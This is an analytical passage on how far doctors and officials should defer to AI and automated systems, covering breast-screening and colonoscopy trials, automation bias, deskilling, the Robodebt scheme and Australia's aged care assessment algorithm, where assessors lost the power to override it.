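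Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers (its sensitivity), compared with 73.8 percent for double reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Missed cancers are counted as "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next round of screening. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The sensitivity with AI is therefore 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent.

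These figures also show that most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. The other 1.2 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. Finding a cancer early may save a woman's life if it is dangerous, but if it is harmless, treatment only hurts her. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

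The 12 percent fall in interval cancers, from 93 cases to 82, was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and they did. So the trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with the program can replace two for most women, and weaker evidence that fewer women will die. It does not show how well the program would do on its own, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

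Hospitals have tried other ways of combining the program and the doctor. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, includes a method in which women in the top 1 percent of predicted risk were called back unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive. This corresponds to the level in the bank example where the program's result takes effect unless somebody steps in.

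### Programs that work without a doctor

Some programs already make diagnoses without a doctor's approval. Sánchez describes a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. It detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. These results met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration, and no specialist checked the images at the clinic. An eye doctor can correct a false alarm when the patient arrives for treatment. But if nobody rechecks the people the program clears, about one in eight patients with the disease goes undiagnosed. The program may still be an improvement at a clinic where most patients would otherwise have no eye examination.

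In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions, with doctors reviewing only an initial batch for each class of drug. A renewal is easier than a diagnosis because a doctor has already chosen the drug. The main risk is that the system misses a change in the patient since then, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine.

### Diagnosis from a written case

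A radiologist can check a marked area on an X-ray in seconds. Checking a diagnosis of a rare disease takes longer, because the doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis.

In a trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, alongside their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The doctors may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

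Later studies were more encouraging. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, McDuff and colleagues at Google tested a medical language model on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 59 percent of cases. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis in about 34 percent of cases without help and 52 percent with the model, so they improved by using it but would have done better still by copying its list.

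Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked clinicians' notes in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The tool let clinicians form their own view before it commented, which may partly explain why it worked better than giving doctors a chatbot.

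Language models have improved a great deal since these studies, so their lead over doctors on written cases is probably larger now. But a written case is easier to diagnose than a real patient, because somebody has already chosen the relevant facts. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, also warn that many older claims of AI beating doctors came from poorly designed comparisons. They think the burden of proof has shifted. Developers once had to persuade doctors that a tool worked, but many people now assume that it does and treat the doctor as someone who signs off on the result.

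### Whether the machine's answer should replace the doctor's

Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia, but a program with a better record than hers finds no sign of it. Under what Lange calls "AI preemptionism", she should replace her own reasons with the program's result and give her suspicion no weight, for the same reason that a hiker with a guide does best to follow the guide at every fork. Under a "total evidence" view, she should give the program's result a great deal of weight but consider it together with her own reasons.

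Philosophers have raised several objections to preemption by human experts, and Lange argues that they are stronger against AI. One objection is that preemption leads to uncritical deference. A layperson may know something the expert doesn't, such as that the patient has just returned from a country with malaria. When a system has an impressive record and nobody can follow its reasoning, users may assume that it has taken such facts into account. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some clinicians saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

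Another objection is that deference can become entrenched, because someone who has learned to trust a bad authority may go on judging it by its own standards. A human expert can reveal that she is unreliable by contradicting herself, hesitating or breaking the accepted rules of her field. Lange argues that an AI system gives fewer such warnings. Sánchez describes how hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had not noticed these failures because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

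This example supports Lange's worry, but it also shows a limit to his solution. A doctor who weighed each alert against her own evidence would still not have learned how many cases the program missed, because that required counting them across thousands of patients.

The third objection is that a doctor who gives up her own reasons may get nothing to replace them. If she abandons her suspicion of pneumonia because of an unexplained result, she no longer understands why she believes what she does. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue for similar reasons that opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes cases. The philosopher Alex London has a good reply, which Lack and colleagues report. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective, and they can justify using an AI system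 in the same way. Trials can justify relying on the program in general, but the doctor still loses something, because trials don't show what to look for if this patient gets worse.

Lack and colleagues cite evidence that explanations from the program make doctors more likely to follow its advice but no better at recognising when that advice is wrong.

Lange's own proposal is that users should defer by default to a system with an established record, except in four situations:

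- The question is outside the area in which the system has been tested.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system has plausibly not considered.

This view is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests. A doctor who is less reliable than the program cannot cite her own disagreement as a conflicting authority, so in an ordinary case she should accept the result under both views. The main difference is the fourth exception, which covers the patient who has just been to a country with malaria. Like Meehl's broken-leg exception, it helps only if doctors can distinguish evidence the program lacks from evidence it has already used but given less weight than they would.

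Lange thinks few current systems meet the requirements for this kind of deference, although some medical imaging programs come close. He also argues that his view protects doctors' skills by giving them a reason to stay involved. Whether it does would depend on how doctors behave in practice, since a doctor can believe she is weighing all the evidence while mostly following the system's recommendation.

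### Expert or instrument

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities", with the kind of authority over belief that people give to experts. Lange classes Hauswald's general account of authority as functionalist, meaning that authority depends on being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. On other accounts an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons.

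Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In the title of a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". The question is fair, because a source with no concern for the truth can still be accurate, as a thermometer can. Mizrahi's point about responsibility matters more for the right to decide than for accuracy, since a patient who is harmed needs somebody to answer for it.

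Comparing AI systems with experts can also mislead people about how much trust the systems deserve. In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau criticises descriptions of such systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses". In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), summarised on PhilPeople, Boisseau denies that experts and machines are opaque in a way that justifies the same blind trust. The paper responds to the argument that patients rightly trust a specialist whose reasoning they cannot follow, so they may trust an equally opaque machine in the same way. Boisseau's objection seems right about doctors, because other specialists can question them and medical boards can remove their licences.

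Majszak and Sartori, replying to Boisseau, argue that AI can have epistemic authority without being an expert. They add that AI may be a new case in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" are not exclusive categories. The label affects what a hospital should check. A hospital tests an instrument by measuring its errors under the conditions in which staff will use it, whereas it judges an expert partly by her training and reputation and expects her ability to carry over to related problems. A program that finds pneumonia on chest scans may be useless for a rarer lung disease, so it is safer to treat image readers as instruments. A language model answers questions across most of medicine, like an expert, but a hospital would still need to measure its errors on each kind of task.

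### When the doctor and the machine disagree

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time and a doctor 80 percent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the AI in 18, only the doctor in 8, and neither in 2. So they disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 69 percent of those. When they agree, they are right in 72 of 74 cases, or 97 percent.

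As with the hiker and the guide, always following the AI gives more right answers than tossing a coin whenever it and the doctor disagree (90 compared with 85). Even if the hospital always follows the AI, the doctor's opinion is still useful because it separates the 74 cases where the two agree, and the answer is almost certainly right, from the 26 that are worth checking again.

A hospital might ask a third person to settle those 26. If a colleague is also right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, she will settle about 21 of them correctly instead of 18, and the total rises from 90 to nearly 93. A less accurate colleague might not help. If she is right with probability q and sides with the doctor, the doctor's answer is the more likely one only when

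8q > 18(1 − q), or q > 0.69.

If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 83 percent. A second opinion from a colleague who is right 80 percent of the time can then no longer improve the result, even though the AI is still wrong in one case out of 20.

All of this changes if the AI and the doctor tend to make mistakes on the same patients. The table compares independent errors with an invented case in which the doctor also makes most of the AI's errors. The AI is still 90 percent accurate and the doctor 80 percent.

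| Per 100 cases | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| AI right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |
| Both right when they agree | 97% | 91% |

When the doctor and the AI make some of the same errors, there is more reason to side with the AI if they disagree, and a diagnosis they agree on is hardly more reliable than the AI's alone. A third opinion would have to be right more than 86 percent of the time to justify overruling the AI.

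In mammography, the errors of AI programs and radiologists seem to overlap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of a program on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5 percent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If the program's errors were independent of the radiologists', these figures would be similar. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because some interval cancers were too small to see or did not exist yet at the time of the mammogram. The older version's figures were 87.1 and 45.0 percent, so the update improved agreement with radiologists on the cancers they had found but did not catch more interval cancers.

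The program could still help with nearly half of the interval cancers, provided that its result is kept separate from the radiologists' readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This arrangement worked better than ordinary double reading.

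The calculation also treats every error as equally bad, which a hospital should not do. Suppose half of the patients have cancer, and the doctor diagnoses it in one patient but the AI does not. The doctor has a 31 percent chance of being right. She should accept that the AI is probably correct but still order a biopsy, because a needless biopsy is much less harmful than an untreated cancer.

The law may make this choice harder. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Sánchez cites an opinion article from September 2026 that reports the first negligence claims against England's health service to list AI as a possible factor. The article advises doctors who accept or reject a recommendation to record a reason other than that a machine produced it.

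### How people use a machine's advice

Psychologists have found people both too suspicious of algorithms and too trusting of them. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants who had seen a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it than those who had not seen it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". In a later study, they found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

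Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in 2019. On tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph, people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from other people. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since Logg's participants had mostly not watched the algorithm fail. A radiologist who uses a program every day will see it fail, but usually after a long run of correct results.

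Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can be very strong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Real programs make far fewer mistakes than this fake one, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in hospitals is unknown.

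This sort of influence would produce the shared errors in the table, where the doctor is right in only two of the ten cases the AI gets wrong. A hospital that shows doctors the AI's answer first may therefore see frequent agreement and mistake it for confirmation.

A program can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. Sánchez's review also includes a small study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers found 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they had the AI's markings. They may have taken the absence of a mark to mean there was no cancer.

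Doctors also defer to wrong advice from people. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Training may not be enough to protect them. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI received suggestions from a language model, and those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it is unclear whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

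In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. For example, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time, an AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to beat either alone. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong.

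If this pattern holds in medicine, a doctor's review improves the results of a weak program and worsens those of a strong one. That supports letting the best programs decide alone, at least on grounds of accuracy. But Vaccaro and colleagues reported an average, and most of the experiments gave people the AI's answer and left them to decide how to use it. The Swedish trial, the background checks in Nairobi and the blinded reading in ScreenTrustCAD each gave the doctor a more specific role. It would make sense to test such arrangements before removing the doctor, and to include a group in which the AI works alone for comparison.

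### Loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In two randomised trials cited by Sánchez, AI that highlights possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one trial and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in the other.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced the same kind of AI with the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 procedures. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. Perhaps the doctors had come to rely on the highlighted boxes and searched less carefully without them.

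The study was observational, so other causes are possible. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, or detection may have been falling anyway. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they could not rule out the rest. The size of the decline is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on loss of skill from medical AI, and nobody knows whether the decline would last or occur in other specialties.

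Even if the loss is real, it may be worth accepting. Suppose AI raises detection by 9 to 14 percentage points when it is on, as in the two trials, and lost skill lowers it by 6 points when the AI is off. Hospitals would then find more adenomas overall if they used AI in more than about 30 to 40 percent of colonoscopies. Pilots and accountants have accepted similar trade-offs in using machines. But this calculation counts only the procedures. Doctors also need their skill to notice when the AI is missing things, and Lange's exceptions to deference depend on that skill, so it is hard to see how his view could protect doctors from losing it unless they regularly practised without the AI.

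Sánchez suggests that hospitals try measuring how well doctors perform without AI and how often they disagree with it. Such tests would detect a decline early and show which doctors can still catch the program's mistakes.

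## Welfare debts and home care in Australia: what happens when staff cannot overrule the system

Judges and doctors can usually ignore a program they disagree with, but staff have had little or no power to do so in two systems run by the Australian government. The government used the first, known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. The second, the Integrated Assessment Tool, has determined since November 2025 how much home care the government will fund for an older person.

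### How Robodebt created false debts

In Australia, unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can get the full payment, however much they earned earlier in the year. The welfare agency had the fortnightly earnings that recipients reported, while the tax office had a yearly total from each employer. From 2016 a program compared the two. If the employer's total was higher and the recipient did not explain the difference, the program spread the total evenly over the period of work the employer had reported, which was often the whole year.

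Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefit from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. Under the income test of the time, the first A$104 a fortnight made no difference, the next A$150 reduced the benefit by 50 cents in the dollar, and anything above that reduced it by 60 cents. An income of A$1,000 would therefore have reduced her benefit by

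0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746 = A$522.60.

By this calculation, the agency had overpaid her A$522.60 of the roughly A$529 she received each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that came to a debt of nearly A$6,800, to which the agency could add a 10 percent fee, although she actually owed nothing.

Averaging income is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but not for students, casual workers and others with irregular earnings, who are also the people most likely to move on and off benefits. This is a simple case of target mismatch, because the program estimated average income while the law based entitlements on income in each fortnight.

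The scheme also moved the burden of proof onto recipients. Previously, an officer who found a discrepancy could ask the employer for payroll records, and the agency had to establish that a debt existed before demanding money. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to recipients telling them to confirm or correct the figures on a website. To contest them, people needed payslips or bank statements, sometimes for a job they had left years before. If they did not reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the program averaged their income. *Robodebt* (2022), a law blog's reprint of findings by a Senate committee, quotes a recipient who asked "How do you fight that?" about officials repeatedly saying the recipient's circumstances had changed when they had not.

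Some people challenged their debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, so no court considered the question, and the agency kept averaging everyone else's income. In the same year Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, warned the head of her department in writing that the scheme was raising false debts, but it continued for more than two years. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had calculated by averaging Deanna Amato's income.

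In 2021, a judge approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, which would bring the total compensation to A$587 million.

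A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging would probably be unlawful unless Parliament changed the law. Nobody told the Cabinet about this advice when it approved the scheme. Holmes also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

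### Whether an algorithm was to blame

Robodebt arguably had very little to do with algorithms. A clerk dividing A$26,000 by 26 by hand would have arrived at the same false debt. Officials chose an unlawful rule and defended it for years after people inside and outside the government had told them what was wrong with it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, takes roughly this view. The Greens' *Ministers must answer why Social Services keep breaking the law* (2026) quotes the Ombudsman's January 2026 statement that "knowingly and deliberately not complying with the law" was central to the scheme.

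But a clerk would have worked more slowly. Staff had been investigating about 20,000 discrepancies a year, while the program sent up to 20,000 letters a week. Officers had sometimes used averaging before 2016, but an officer with the warehouse worker's file would have seen that her claim began just after her job ended, and might have phoned the employer. Automation removed the person most likely to notice the error. It also spared the agency the work of correcting mistakes, which fell to recipients.

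Computers can also keep applying a rule after officials have lost the legal power to apply it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigated a system that cancelled job seekers' payments. Parliament had changed the law, but nobody had updated the system to match. This could happen without any official choosing to break the law, so the case is better evidence about automation than Robodebt is.

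The first view explains why the debts were unlawful, and the second explains why there were so many. Even if the program had guessed people's fortnightly earnings correctly 95 percent of the time, the law would still have required the agency to have proof that a particular person owed money. Letting staff override the program would have helped people whose files reached a careful officer, but only ministers and senior officials could have removed the rule. The Integrated Assessment Tool differs because its rule is law, and the dispute is about what staff should do when the tool gives the wrong answer for one person.

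### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets funding

In 2021, another Royal Commission, into aged care, recommended a single assessment process to replace the existing ones. The government developed the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) in response. On 1 November 2025 it also replaced its home care packages with Support at Home, which pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing. GEN Aged Care Data's *Support at Home Program* lists eight funding levels for new entrants, from about A$11,000 to about A$78,000 a year.

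An assessor visits or phones the older person and works through a long digital form, which can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs. The form includes 11 tests that clinicians have validated separately, on matters such as mobility, memory, depression and incontinence. Assessors use the tests that seem relevant, so few people take them all. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the program that turns the answers into a funding level as a rules-based algorithm. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, explains that the calculation has three layers:

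1. The person's functional abilities, such as whether she can walk or dress without help.
2. How well her needs are already met, for instance by a husband who cooks.
3. "Compounding factors" that make her situation more complicated than that of someone with similar abilities and help.

The first two layers appear in the Aged Care Rules 2025, which have the force of law. The third, a set of regression equations that give each factor a numerical weight, is not in the Rules.

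A separate algorithm gives each person a priority category, which affects how long she waits for funding and can matter as much as her funding level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home – the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025) explains that people in the urgent category always receive full funding, while others may first receive an interim 60 percent. Someone approved for A$30,000 a year would then receive A$18,000 a year until the rest arrived. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that a 91-year-old man in Melbourne died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had set for him.

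Assessors can also type notes into the form, but the notes affect neither the funding level nor the priority. They help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out how the person might use the money. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked officials at a hearing how important the notes could be if they affected neither. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an official replied that an assessment was about more than those two things.

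### The end of overrides

Assessors could overrule the tool during its early trials. Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided to remove this power in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, and the change took effect with the new program. The assessment manual issued for 1 November 2025 allowed overrides only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as care at the end of life. It did not allow assessors to move a person from one level of ongoing home support to another. The department's papers give the example of a move from level 3 to level 4, a difference of nearly A$8,000 a year.

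The software still had an override button, which prompted assessors for a reason. The department planned to monitor how often assessors pressed it and to raise any misuse with their employers. In its prepared answers to likely questions, the department said assessors could not override the result for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, although they could choose tests designed for these groups.

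After the assessment, another official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision but also has to accept the algorithm's level. Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was, and Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, said it was to check that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She said the human decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers described the person accurately. So the delegate formally decides but has no real authority over the result, unlike the loan officer in the usual worry, who may overrule a program but never does.

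An unhappy applicant has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Formally, this is a decision with appeal, the fourth level on the ladder in the bank example. But the Rules define the criteria for each funding level, and a reviewer who has to apply them can presumably correct a wrong answer on the form but can't change how the formula weighs the answers. For an applicant whose answers are correct but undervalued by the formula, the system is much closer to the fifth level, a final decision.

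### The government's case

Greg Pugh, the official responsible for home support, told the hearing that "the old system wasn't working". Assessors had wide discretion, and people with similar clinical needs received very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 percent of home care packages at level four, the highest under the old system, but up to 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Recipients had also accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had been allocated more than they needed.

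The first figure is good evidence of inconsistency. Some places have older or sicker populations, but need alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may be unable to find a provider or may be saving for an emergency. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate, cites a survey of retirement villages in which some residents said that services were unavailable. That survey covers the new program, which began in November 2025, but the shortage of care workers existed before then.

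Funds are also limited, so assigning one person a higher level can mean that someone else waits longer. According to the Audit Office, about 113,150 people were waiting just for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Suppose a region has A$3 million a year to spend on 100 people, an average of A$30,000 each. If assessors move 20 of them up a level at about A$9,000 more each, the extra A$180,000 would have paid for six other people, whom the assessors never meet when they decide who needs more help.

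The Inspector-General accepts that the tool was designed for consistency but thinks it also serves to ration care and limit spending. The government could reply that somebody has to ration care when there is not enough for everyone, and that a published rule is fairer than relying on assessors who differ in generosity. That seems right, but it is a reason to tell people openly how much of their result comes from their needs and how much from the budget. Someone who is given level 3 because level 4 is too expensive should not be told that level 3 is what she needs.

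### Whether overrides undermine consistency

The strongest objection to overrides is that they would bring back the differences between assessors that the tool was built to remove. One assessor would raise a fifth of her results and another almost none. Families who know how to argue would get more support. Assessors would also find it harder to refuse angry relatives, because they could no longer truthfully say that they have no power to change the result.

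Overrides would also tend to increase funding. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the Senate's bill to restore them would let assessors overturn a result that they think underestimates someone's needs or priority. The senators did not propose overrides in the other direction, so spending would rise even if assessors' mistakes were evenly balanced. For example, if the tool were right about everyone, and assessors overestimated the needs of 10 percent of people and underestimated those of another 10 percent, only the overestimates would lead to overrides.

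One reply is that the tool gives the same result to people with the same answers, who may not have the same needs. Imagine two women of 84 who give identical answers about walking, washing and memory. An assessor notes that one of them is about to lose her daughter's help because the daughter is moving overseas. If the form has no box for this, the women get the same funding, which is consistent in a sense but hardly equal treatment. The government could add a box, and should if such cases are common, but no form can cover every circumstance.

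Human judgement also remains in the system, because assessors still choose the tests and record the answers. One assessor may write that a man walks unaided because he managed it that morning, while another may write that he needs help because he fell last week. According to the department, about 24 percent of assessments take place by phone, in which case the assessor cannot watch the person walk. The tool therefore removes differences in how assessors convert a person's situation into a funding level, but not differences in how they describe that situation.

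A ban on overrides might make those descriptions less reliable. An assessor who believes that a man needs level 5 but sees the tool produce level 4 can go back and change an answer to raise the result. No published evidence shows how often this happens. An override would leave a record with a reason, but a changed answer looks like any other fact about the man and enters the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm.

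Consistency also has little value for people whom the tool consistently gets wrong. As in the discussion of sentencing, average squared error equals bias² plus noise². Suppose assessors' funding decisions are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of A$6,000. The tool has no noise, but it underfunds most people by A$2,000 and people with one rare disease by A$8,000. In thousands of dollars, the average squared errors are as follows:

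| | Assessors | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | 36 | 4 |
| People with the rare disease | 36 | 64 |

The tool is far better for most people but worse for the small group, so in this example assessors should be able to override some people's results but not everyone's.

Motor neurone disease, which progressively takes away the ability to move, speak and breathe, may be a real example. A person with the disease can need much more help three months after an assessment than on the day itself, so a formula based mostly on present abilities could easily give too little. In his *Senate Speech*, Paul Scarr described a person with the disease who had sought more support, and said he was increasingly concerned that assessors could not override the tool. The charity MND Australia, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), wanted the algorithm itself investigated, not only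 the complaints about it.

If the problem affects everyone with a particular disease, though, changing the rule is better than an override because it helps all of them, including those whose assessors would not have intervened. Overrides are most useful for combinations of circumstances too rare to justify a rule, and for the period before the department finds out that a rule needs changing. If assessors in several cities keep raising the results of people with the same condition, the department can also see that the rule may be at fault and investigate.

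The government could also allow overrides but limit how much they reduce consistency. It could require a second assessor to agree, publish each region's override rate, or let assessors reduce funding as well as increase it. The resulting decisions may or may not be more accurate, since most bail judges made worse decisions when they overrode a score and a few made better ones. But an outright ban on overrides prevents anyone from finding out which assessors make better decisions when they override.

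Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the Senate's bill would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and lengthen waits by about five months. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated. They also imply that overrides would be extremely common. If the lower figure covered four years, the usual span of an Australian budget forecast, it would pay to move about 170,000 people up a level at A$9,000 each per year. Yet Rae has said that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Both statements could be true if assessors would override the tool mostly when it was right, but Rae would have to show that.

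### What the trials tested

The department defends the algorithm partly by pointing out that it built the tool on data from more than 22,000 assessments. It started making prototypes in 2020 and ran a small "living lab" trial in 2022, overseen by Flinders University, in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments.

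This is a large sample, but the national trial collected the data to design the funding levels, not to test whether the finished algorithm put people at the right one. In a report among the department's papers, consultants from Taylor Fry assessed whether the data were suitable for building a classification system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. They did not review the modelling, and they wrote that their scope did not include examining whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to determine anyone's funding.

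Fewer than 3 percent of the 22,002 participants, or fewer than about 660 people, took the depression test or each of the two incontinence tests, probably because most did not meet the criteria. Very few took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors to use them. Results for people with depression or dementia could therefore rest on far less data than readers would expect from a trial of this size.

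The department also has evidence from outside this trial. It told the Ombudsman that it had used more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 to inform changes to the algorithm. These would be very useful for estimating how many people would be placed at each level and what that would cost. But no number of assessments could show that level 4 is enough for a particular kind of person unless someone also recorded how much care such people turned out to need.

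Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* makes a similar criticism. Experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need, and no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. So the algorithm may reproduce expert opinion accurately, but nobody knows how accurate that opinion was. The article's other technical criticism, that the errors of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them, is weaker, because the errors partly cancel if they are independent. The typical error in a sum of 11 equally noisy scores is then about 3.3 times the error in one score, while the sum can be 11 times as large. Errors matter most for people near a cut-off, where one wrong answer can cost thousands of dollars a year.

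### What the reviews show

Officials told the Senate hearing that the department had received about 800 requests for internal review since November 2025. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13 percent. Aged Care Guide reports a larger set of 541 outcomes. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 people withdrew their requests and 102 requests had no legal standing. The 132 decisions changed or set aside were 59 percent of the 224 that reviewers decided either way, and 24 percent of all 541.

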